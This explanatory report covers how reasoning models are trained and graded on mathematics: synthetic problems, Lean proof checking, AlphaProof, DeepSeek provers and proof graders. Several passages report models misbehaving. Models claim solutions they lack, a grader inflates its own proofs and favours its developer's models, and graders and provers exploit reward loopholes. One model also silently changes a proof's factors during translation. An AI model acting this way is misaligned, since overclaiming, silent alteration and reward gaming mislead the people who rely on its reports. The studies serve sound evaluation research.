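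Each question then went through the following tests, mostly with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

1. Two separate attempts produced an answer, with a third attempt if they disagreed.
2. A model looked for evidence against the answer, for example by substituting it back into the conditions of the problem.
3. Short programs checked the arithmetic, and image tools checked the quantities the solution claimed to have read from the picture.
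4. A model weighed the objections and could keep the answer, change it or reject the question.
5. A fixed rule admitted the question only if every test had passed.

The team used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on three versions of a set of 130,000 problems. Before training, the model averaged 54.73% on five tests.

| Training problems | Average score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
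| Original questions | 55.24% | – |
| Harder questions with a model's answers | 57.06% | 1.82 points |
| Harder questions with tested answers | 59.12% | 2.06 points |

The two changes together added 3.88 points. Better answers contributed slightly more than harder questions, and may also account for some of the gain credited to harder questions, because the rewritten questions had new answers too. Li and colleagues considered many of the original answers too unreliable for rewards. The average reward in training was higher on the harder questions (0.43) than on the original ones (0.35), which would be odd if only their difficulty had changed.

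A separate experiment varied the amount of tested data. The model scored 54.52% with 10,000 problems, no better than before training, and its score rose steadily to 59.12% with 130,000. But every run made one pass through its data, so the largest run also had 13 times as much training as the smallest. Each result comes from a single run, and the team advises caution with differences of less than a point on any one test.

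The tests can still all miss the same error. In a small audit of 60 problems, the team found about three where every attempt and every check misread the image in the same way. The team suggests using different models for solving and checking.

### Programs that generate a problem with its answer

An ordinary program can create a problem and a way to check the answer without any language model. A Sudoku generator fills a grid correctly and then hides some cells. The checker only tests whether a submitted grid follows the rules, so it accepts any valid solution. An integration generator makes a random function and differentiates it, and the problem is to recover the original from the derivative. Differentiation follows mechanical rules but integration often needs a clever step, so the program can set problems it could not solve.

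Several groups published collections of such generators in 2025, including Stojanovski and colleagues' *Reasoning Gym*. Those collections kept the mix of difficulty fixed during training, according to *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). *RLVE* has 400 hand-written generators, each with adjustable difficulty. A sorting generator, for example, makes its problems harder by lengthening the list. Training starts at the easiest level, and when the model gets 90% of the problems at its current level right, the program adds a harder level and eventually drops the easiest.

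This answers the objection that synthetic problems are too easy, at least for puzzles. With a fixed set of easy sorting problems, the model soon solved all of them and learned nothing more. With a very wide fixed range, most problems were too easy or too hard at any moment. Nobody could have set the right range for every generator in advance, since after 400 steps models had reached levels from 0 to 12, depending on the puzzle.

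The team then used the puzzles to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had already trained on its ProRL problems until it stopped improving. About 1,100 hours of GPU time raised the model's average on six tests of math, code and logic by 3.37 points, while continuing with the original problems for 3,600 hours added 0.49 points. The puzzles helped even though they look nothing like the tests, but the experiment covers only a very small model.

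The variety of problems mattered more than their number. A single generator can produce any number of problems, but models trained on 4, 16 and 256 generators did progressively better on 50 kinds of puzzle they had not been trained on. Adding variety means writing more generators, which Zeng and colleagues did by hand. When they asked leading models to write generators, the questions were often ambiguous, the problems invalid or too similar, and the checkers unable to handle unusual answers.

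Calculus allows a stricter guarantee. *VERIFY-RL* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks a hard derivative into easier ones by applying rules such as the chain rule, which ensures that each smaller problem is simpler than the original and that its solution is part of the original's solution. When a language model proposed the smaller problems instead, 21.6% failed at least one of the paper's three tests. Training on the rule-based problems raised accuracy on the hardest derivatives from 32% to 68%. However, the method depends on the rules of differentiation, and problems in other kinds of mathematics can seldom be divided so cleanly.

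### Tasks checked by running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have the model invent its own tasks and let a computer find the answers. The model writes a short program and an input, and running the program gives the output. Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number and the input is 347, so the output is 14. This gives three kinds of task:

- The model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 14.
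- The model sees the program and the output and has to find a suitable input. It can answer 347 or 59, because the checker runs the program on whatever number it gives.
- The model sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The checker tests it on other inputs as well.

The same model proposes the tasks and solves them, and it earns rewards for both. It started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The system runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives two different outputs. For a proposed task, the reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none succeed. A task that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875.

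The table compares the result with models of the same size that were trained on problems written by humans. All of them come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, but they did not all start from the same version. The overall score is the mean of the other two scores.

| Model | Human problems used | Code | Math | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | – | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
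| The same model after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 code | 61.3% | 33.5% | 47.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 math | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 math and code | 37.2% | 45.8% | 41.5% |

The self-taught model had the best overall score, but the models trained on human-written math problems did better at math. The method's results also depended on the starting model. It raised the overall score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters by 3.2 points, while ordinary training on about 8,500 human-written problems raised it by 4.5. The Qwen models had learned from large amounts of human code and mathematics beforehand, so "zero data" describes only the final stage of training.

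*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) independently examines the method with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The proposed tasks became harder during training, so the reward for difficulty worked, but the models' output became less varied, as it also does in ordinary RLVR. Given many attempts per test problem, the untrained models did as well as the trained ones or slightly better, which suggests that training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Chae and colleagues also changed the reward to favour tasks that the model solves half the time, and accuracy fell by 2%. They recommend directly rewarding variety in the proposed tasks.

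### Have synthetic problems replaced human ones?

Models have not written their own problems in any documented training of a strong reasoning model. R1's math and code problems came from exams, contests and GitHub, and programs generated only some of its logic problems. OpenAI has not said where o1's problems came from.

Open collections rely more on synthetic material, but much of it comes from human work. TinyGSM grew out of GSM8K, Composition-RL joins MATH problems, and even the large sets of model-translated Lean statements start from problems people wrote. *RLVE* and *Absolute Zero* use no human-written problems during reinforcement learning, but their largest models had 7 billion and 14 billion parameters respectively, and *RLVE*'s main gains were on models with 1.5 billion parameters.

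## What do formal proof libraries offer that answer keys do not?

Formal proof libraries make it possible to mark problems that have no answer key, including problems nobody has solved. But a person or a model first has to translate each problem into a formal language such as Lean, and translations often mean something slightly different from the original. From 2024, DeepMind, DeepSeek and others used proof checkers to train strong specialist provers. No published account shows that formal proofs helped train the first general reasoning models.

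### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura created Lean, the formal language behind most of this work, in 2013. A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof, and a complete one can fit in two lines:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that for any two claims p and q, given a proof h that both are true, "q and p" is also true. The second line builds the proof from the right half of h, which proves q, followed by the left half, which proves p. If someone swapped the halves, Lean would report an error, because the first position needs a proof of q and would contain a proof of p.

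Longer proofs use tactics, commands that stand for many small steps, such as simplifying an expression or starting an induction. Tactics can contain bugs, so Lean expands their output into a full proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks it against the rules of logic. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but a sound kernel will reject any invalid step it produces.

An answer matcher can reward flawed reasoning that happens to end in the right answer, and Minerva produced such reasoning most often on the hardest problems. Lean's acceptance of a proof is as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones. Lean also needs no answer key, so a model can practise on a claim whose truth nobody knows by trying to prove both the claim and its negation.

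Lean also gives feedback before a proof is finished. After each tactic, it lists what remains to be proved or reports an error, so a program can search through possible steps and immediately drop any that fail. This feedback doesn't require a process reward model. However, Lean checks only that each step is legal, and a prover can keep making legal steps forever without getting closer to the goal.

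The main disadvantage for training is that Lean rejects a lot of correct mathematics. A formal proof has to include routine arguments that a written proof may skip with the word "clearly". An attempt with the right idea but poor Lean therefore earns the same reward as one that lacks the idea.

Developers also have to close a few loopholes. Lean lets authors use "sorry" as a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof, or add new axioms that assume the result. A training program must reject both. According to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, a judge called Comparator launched in June 2026. It runs submitted proofs in isolation and checks them again independently.

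### Mathlib

Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean. A community of mathematicians and programmers, many of them volunteers, started it in July 2017 and reviews every addition publicly on GitHub. They finished converting the library from Lean 3 to Lean 4 in July 2023, and the new version passed 20,000 contributions in January 2025. By 2025 Mathlib held more than 200,000 theorems and about 100,000 definitions.

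Mathlib's theorems make a poor set of training problems for reinforcement learning. Their proofs are on GitHub, so a base model has probably been trained on many of them. Contributors divide a subject into small, reusable lemmas, so a great many proofs take a line or two, while some of the major theorems are far too hard for a model in training. They also usually state a result once, in its most general form, and the library contains few problems that require a trick for one particular case, as contest problems do.

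Mathlib is still essential for making problems, because nobody can state a problem about prime numbers or integrals in Lean until someone has defined them. Its definitions cover much of university mathematics. Provers also use its theorems in their proofs, and Mathlib's own proofs are the largest body of Lean that a model can imitate.

### Provers before AlphaProof

OpenAI's GPT-f (2020) was an early attempt to have a language model write formal proofs. It used Metamath, an older formal language with its own library, and proved about 56% of the library theorems that OpenAI had held back for testing. In 2021 a group that included OpenAI researchers released miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal statements taken from school contests, olympiads, the MATH dataset and course material. A Lean version of GPT-f proved 29.2% of the statements in the test half, with eight attempts per problem.

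The prover in OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) solved problems from two American contests, the AMC 12 and the Invitational, and two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's researchers wrote a few hundred formal statements of varying difficulty, without proofs. The model searched for proofs, trained on the ones that Lean accepted and then searched again. STaR, which appeared a month later, used nearly the same loop with an answer key in place of Lean. The model's score on the miniF2F test rose to 36.6%. The supply of problems was small because the researchers had to write the statements by hand.

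### How DeepMind trained AlphaProof

DeepMind removed that limit by having a model do the translation. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024. AlphaProof combines a language model with the search method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

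1. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements.
2. AlphaProof's own network learned to imitate human proofs from Mathlib.
3. For each statement, the network suggested tactics and estimated how far the proof was from completion. A search program tried the most promising tactics in Lean and continued from the results.
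4. The system looked for a proof or a disproof. When it found either, the network trained on it and became better at suggesting tactics.

The 80 million statements came from about 1 million problems, an average of about 80 versions per problem. Some versions were easier than the original and others harder, which makes it more likely that a model will find some it can solve only part of the time.

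When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, DeepMind had it generate many variants, such as special cases, and train on them until it could prove the original. This method can make progress on a problem with a solve rate of zero, which earlier training methods could not, but it works only because Lean can check proofs of the new variants without an answer key.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. Google DeepMind (2024) described this as the level of a silver medallist. But the conditions were easier than for the human contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of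 them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

### DeepSeek-Prover and its successors

DeepSeek published a more modest version of the same plan in May 2024. For the first DeepSeek-Prover, it used a model to translate about 870,000 contest problems into Lean and kept about 712,000 statements after filtering. The prover worked on each statement and its negation in parallel, so that it did not use all its proof attempts on false statements. DeepSeek trained the model on the proofs it found and repeated the process.

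DeepSeek-Prover version 1.5, from August 2024, was trained using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. R1-Zero, released five months later, used the same training loop with an answer matcher instead of a proof checker. In version 2, from April 2025, DeepSeek's general model V3 split a theorem into smaller claims, and a 7-billion-parameter prover proved them one by one. DeepSeek then used the combined proofs, together with V3's chains of thought, to train a 671-billion-parameter prover.

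| Prover | Date | miniF2F test problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, Lean version | 2021 | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's prover | 2022 | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover | May 2024 | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | August 2024 | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 88.9% |
| Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | July 2025 | 99.6% |

Attempts per problem range across the rows from eight for GPT-f to 8,192 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so part of the increase comes from more computing at test time.

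Researchers have since moved to harder tests. According to Lean FRO, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, where Seed-Prover reached silver. A prover from the company Axiom solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam Competition, an American contest for undergraduates, during the contest. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus, which had solved nine of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems without human help.

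lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, which opened in June 2026, collects theorems that are hard to formalize but usually have a known proof in ordinary language. The organizers wanted most of them to be out of reach of the public models of the time. In an early version of the ranking, Seed-Prover led with 45 theorems. In a later one lean-eval put Axiom's prover first with 264, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, whose proof dates from 2025. The organizers add problems over time, so the two counts don't measure progress on a fixed test.

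### When valid Lean means something else

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended, and small conventions can make it mean something else. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n can therefore be proved false in Lean, even though it looks like school algebra. If n is 0, then n − 1 is also 0, and adding 1 gives 1.

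Contradictory assumptions are worse for training, because anything follows from a contradiction. If a translator turns "a number z with z² = −1" into "every number z has z² = −1", the prover can derive any conclusion and earn the reward. DeepSeek used a model to grade each translation and filter out bad ones, then had the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. It dropped any statement for which the prover succeeded.

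Measured error rates for translation into formal statements are high. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that AlphaProof's translator succeeded on the first attempt 60% of the time. Human translators also make mistakes. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) compared the formal statements in miniF2F with the original problems and found discrepancies in more than half. The researchers also built a pipeline that started from the original problems, translated each one and then proved it. It solved about 36%, and about 70% after they corrected the benchmark. The audit of five formal benchmarks in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that miniF2F is not unusual.

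A mistranslated problem does less harm in training than in testing. A wrong answer key leads the checker to reward wrong answers, but a proof checker still rewards only valid proofs of a mistranslated statement, and proving that statement may be equally good practice. The exceptions are statements with contradictory assumptions, which earn the prover easy rewards, and false statements, which waste computing unless the prover also tries to disprove them. DeepMind could therefore train on tens of millions of imperfect translations, whereas it had people translate the olympiad problems it tested on.

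Translating a proof into Lean is a separate task from translating the statement it proves. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) use the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1 because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They wrote a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, to translate it into Lean. The model corrected the factors without flagging the change and returned a valid proof. Anyone who assumed the written proof was correct because Lean accepted the translation would have been mistaken.

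They also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities is in general harder than any computational problem. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary mathematics.

### Formal proof and general reasoning models

R1's training problems included no formal proofs, although DeepSeek had released two versions of DeepSeek-Prover before R1. OpenAI's documents on o1 don't make clear whether its training used Lean. A plausible reason for leaving Lean out is that large sets of problems with answer keys already existed, and a general base model wrote correct solutions to them much more often than it wrote correct Lean.

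Later results also suggest that formal proof was not necessary for strong mathematical reasoning. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six olympiad problems in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits and without tools. Former medallists graded the proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the team did "very little" olympiad-specific work. OpenAI did not publish its training method, so formal proofs could still have been part of the general training.

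General models seem to have influenced provers mostly, rather than the other way around. Justin Asher wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that research groups used to generate a lot of Lean statements and train a special system on them with tree search, as DeepMind had done. By mid-2025, he said, they were teaching general language models to write Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 fits this description, since it reasons at length in ordinary language before it writes the proof.

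General models now use Lean to check their own research. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results on long-standing open problems that a pre-release version of Astra had found. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in tokens. In September Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

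On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger batch, 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others.

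Lean always catches sign errors, and catching them matters more when a model fails on most problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if all 372 groups were sound, it solved roughly one in eleven. If someone graded written proofs instead and passed only 5% of the failed attempts, about a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong, by the same arithmetic as for lenient test suites.

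The Lean proofs do not yet cover what specialists most want to know. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but worries about errors in those without Lean proofs. The results with Lean proofs may also be the ones that were easier to formalize, so their reliability may not carry over to the rest.

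A Lean proof of a result does not guarantee that the accompanying manuscript is correct. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found differences. One estimate in the manuscript bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes the Lean version weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different proof in Lean. They claim only that Lean has not checked the manuscript, not that the manuscript is wrong.

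According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Either proof would earn the reward in training, since Lean had accepted the theorem. Mathematicians who want to understand the result have to work from the manuscript, and its argument still needs a grader.

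## How can proofs written in ordinary language be graded?

Grading a proof written in ordinary language requires following the argument and judging each step. Experts do this for exams and contests, and since 2025 developers have increasingly used language models to do it in training. The best of these graders can be used to rank models and train a strong prover, but they still misjudge many individual proofs.

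### What an answer key leaves out

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad concerns Pascal's triangle, in which row n lists the number of ways to choose 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n objects from n. The task is to find every k for which the kth powers of the numbers in row n add up to a multiple of n + 1, whatever the value of n. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so its total is 2 + 2ᵏ, which is divisible by 3 only if k is even. A solver who stops there could correctly answer "all even k" and get full reward from an answer matcher without doing the hard part, which is proving that every even k works for every n.

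Many olympiad problems ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare with a key. Others ask for a construction, an object with certain properties. A program can often test one particular object, but not a general method that is supposed to work for every size. Open questions have no answer key because nobody knows the answer.

Developers can turn some proof problems into questions with checkable answers, as Nvidia did with 260,000 forum problems, but the new question may be much easier. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a geometry problem that asks for a proof that a certain angle is 45°. The new version asks for a third of the angle, so anyone who draws the figure accurately can measure it and answer 15 without proving anything. DeepSeek left proof problems out of R1's training, and the Big-Math collection also excludes them.

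### Testing models on the US olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave leading reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could reach the training data. Each model tried every problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stage of selection for one.

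The US olympiad has no public marking scheme, so the team wrote one for each problem, using solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum that the judges had verified. The judges practised on three problems from 2024. Two judges then independently marked each solution out of seven points, without knowing which model had written it.

The first version of the study, from March 2025, tested six models. R1 did best, averaging 2.0 points out of 42, or 4.8%, while OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2 and o3-mini 0.9. The critic Gary Marcus called the results "dismal" in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. R1 had scored 79.8% on the 2024 Invitational, a contest through which students qualify for this olympiad.

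Petrov and colleagues later added five models. Grok 3 also averaged 2.0 points, but o4-mini averaged 8.0, o3 averaged 9.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 and the May 2025 version of R1 averaged 12.6, or 30% of the maximum. Most of these points came from the two easiest problems. The judges could not grade the later models fully blind, and o3, o4-mini and the new R1 came out after the problems were public.

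The most common errors were faulty logic and unjustified steps. o3-mini in particular often skipped crucial steps by calling them "trivial". Models also checked a few small cases and concluded that the pattern always held. This is a good way to find a final answer, so answer-key training rewards it, but it doesn't prove the claim. On the Pascal's triangle problem, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. One model, QwQ, worked out that every even k satisfies the condition but boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that always requires a boxed answer.

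The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the judges found only two attempts, both by o3, in which a model admitted that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Training with an answer key gives a model no reason to admit failure, since a wrong solution earns 0 whether or not the model admits it.

### Answers and proofs at olympiad level

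R1's fall from 79.8% to 4.8% overstates how much worse it is at proofs than at answers, because the olympiad problems are also harder than those of the Invitational. Luong and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built two tests that allow a fairer comparison. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems with short answers, and IMO-ProofBench has 60 that require proofs. Both reach the level of the hardest problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A program or model can mark the answers, but experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7.

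| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think, olympiad version | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

R1 and o3 scored almost the same on short answers, but o3 scored more than five times as high on the advanced proofs. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 on short answers but scored lower on basic proofs. A developer who tracked only final answers would have misjudged which model wrote better proofs. The two tests use different problems, so the gaps between columns only roughly measure how far proof skill lagged behind short-answer skill.

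### How well language models grade proofs

Human grading is expensive even for a test. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, 48 experts worked for more than 1,000 hours.

Petrov and colleagues tested whether models could replace their judges. They gave three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of good grading. The table shows average scores out of 42 for some of the models whose proofs they graded.

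| Author of the proofs | Experts | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

When grading its own proofs, o3-mini gave about 22 times as many points as the experts did, and it rated the worst set of proofs above the best. Training a prover on its scores would have taught the prover almost nothing about correctness. o4-mini's grades were much closer to the experts', but it gave proofs by OpenAI models 41.3% more points after adjusting for quality.

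Google DeepMind got better agreement with experts by using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and giving it the problem, the proof, a reference solution and a grading guide. The team compared Gemini's average score for each of 14 public models with the experts' average. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But it was only 0.87 across 170 internal systems.

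These correlations make the grader look more reliable than it is on a single proof, because averaging over 30 problems cancels many errors. Luong and colleagues also had models sort 1,000 proofs into correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect, without a reference solution or grading guide. The four categories were about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. Short answers are much easier to judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 98.9% of them.

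Google DeepMind's grader sometimes missed errors in a proof's overall logic and sometimes marked down correct proofs for taking an unusual route. Both faults matter more in training than in testing, because they reward the prover for leaving the kinds of gap the grader overlooks and discourage it from finding unusual methods.

Expert graders disagree too. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the proofs and settled their differences by discussion. Results differ more sharply between the studies by Petrov and Luong, which both had experts grade proofs by the May version of R1 for the same US olympiad problems. Petrov's judges gave full marks to all four of its attempts at problem 1, while Luong's experts gave it no points on its single attempt at each of the six problems. The proofs were different, but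 luck seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, so one panel may have been stricter or the two teams may have set up the model differently.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that, when grading proofs, the best cheap open models agree with pass-or-fail marks as well as leading models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost. The cheap models ranked differently on different benchmarks, so the study does not recommend any one of them.

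### How DeepSeek trained a prover and its grader together

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek published a method for training on proofs too. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs without a reference solution, then used its scores to train a prover.

1. The team collected 17,503 problems from contest pages on the Art of Problem Solving website. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and experts scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0.
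2. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and then give it a score. Its reward was higher the closer its score came to the experts'.
3. This reward had a loophole, since a grader could give the right score to a flawed proof while inventing the faults. Experts therefore scored some of the grader's reports, and the team trained a second grader on these marks to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. The first grader's reward was then multiplied by the second grader's mark.
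4. The prover wrote proofs and learned from the grader's scores. It also had to assess its own proof in the same form as the grader, and it earned part of its reward for an honest assessment.
5. As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot. The team had the grader examine each new proof many times and used the second grader to confirm any faults it reported. A proof got a low score if enough reports held up, and a 1 if none did. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.
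6. The grader trained on the new scores, and the cycle started again.

In the last two rounds, the automatic scores replaced expert scores entirely. DeepSeek says its checks showed that they agreed well with expert judgement. The second grader had also raised the average quality of the first grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, by its own scoring, without changing how often the first grader gave the right score.

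The prover's reward, for an output in the required format, is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives its own proof, and m is the mark for the quality of the prover's self-assessment. The table gives the reward when m is 1.

| Quality of the proof (s) | Prover's own score (s′) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
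| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Flawed (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed (0) | 1 | 0 |

Bluffing therefore lowers the prover's score, though it would not under an answer key. The prover's best strategy is to find and fix faults in its proof before finishing, since a correct proof still scores far higher than an honest admission of failure.

For hard problems, DeepSeek also used the grader in a search. The model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and graded each one 64 times. It then revised the 64 best proofs, using eight of the grading reports on each. The search stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 gradings.

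Requiring a unanimous pass is a strict test if the grader's errors are independent. If one reading catches a particular flaw only 10% of the time, the chance that all 64 readings miss it is about 0.1%, though no number of readings will catch a flaw that the grader never notices. But if the grader wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time, only about 4% of correct proofs pass all 64 readings. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found the same trade-off, with a unanimous vote accepting fewer bad proofs and a majority vote accepting more good ones.

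With this search, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam Competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts recruited by DeepSeek graded the proofs, and no independent grading has been reported. The problems had also been public for months, so the model might have seen solutions in its training text. Having seen solutions can raise a score considerably. In Google DeepMind's tests, Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the 2025 US olympiad problems and 11.1% on 18 newly written ones.

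DeepSeek's model also did well on IMO-ProofBench, a test with new problems, where DeepSeek's experts rated it ahead of Google DeepMind's olympiad model on the basic problems and close to that model on the advanced ones. A claim that it outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-league problems is weaker evidence, because the grader was the one the model had been trained to satisfy.

DeepSeek had given up on process reward models for R1 because a model in training learns to exploit them. The new grader could be exploited in the same way, but it grades whole proofs, a second grader checks its reports, and it keeps training on the prover's latest work.

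### Training on written scoring guides

DeepSeek used one general scoring guide for every problem. A rubric is more specific and lists what a good answer to a particular question must contain. For the Pascal's triangle problem, a rubric could give a point for ruling out odd k and the rest for the proof that even k always works. Specific criteria make a grader's job easier, but someone has to write them, and a rubric based on one solution may undervalue a different one.

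In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a Huawei model on questions about images, where answers are often only partly checkable. Several leading models drafted criteria for each question, and another model merged them into one list.

- If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model can't see the correct value, so it can't copy it.
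- For any other criterion, a model acting as judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. It sees a written reference but not the image, so it can't fill in facts that the answer left out.
- Some criteria are essential. If an answer fails one of them, or only partly meets two, its reward is 0 however well it does on the rest.

Yu and colleagues have programs do as much of the marking as possible, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Compared with ordinary RLVR on the same three sets of training questions, rubrics raised the average over 15 tests by a modest 0.8 to 1.7 points. None of the tests required an olympiad proof. Proofs would also benefit less from splitting the marking this way, because a program can check a stated value or bound but not most of the argument that leads to it.

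### Olympiad results in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's 2025 result at the International Mathematical Olympiad has the clearest outside confirmation. Its Gemini Deep Think wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Dawn (2025) quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score in a statement that Google published. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, but former medallists working for OpenAI, not the olympiad's organisers, graded its proofs.

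Some people objected to calling even Google's result official. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the olympiad's coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the result, according to Simon Willison's weblog. The blogger sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, argued that consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from grading through channels that all the olympiad's officials endorse, and that an arbiter outside the companies should set the conditions.

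| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Olympiad coordinators |
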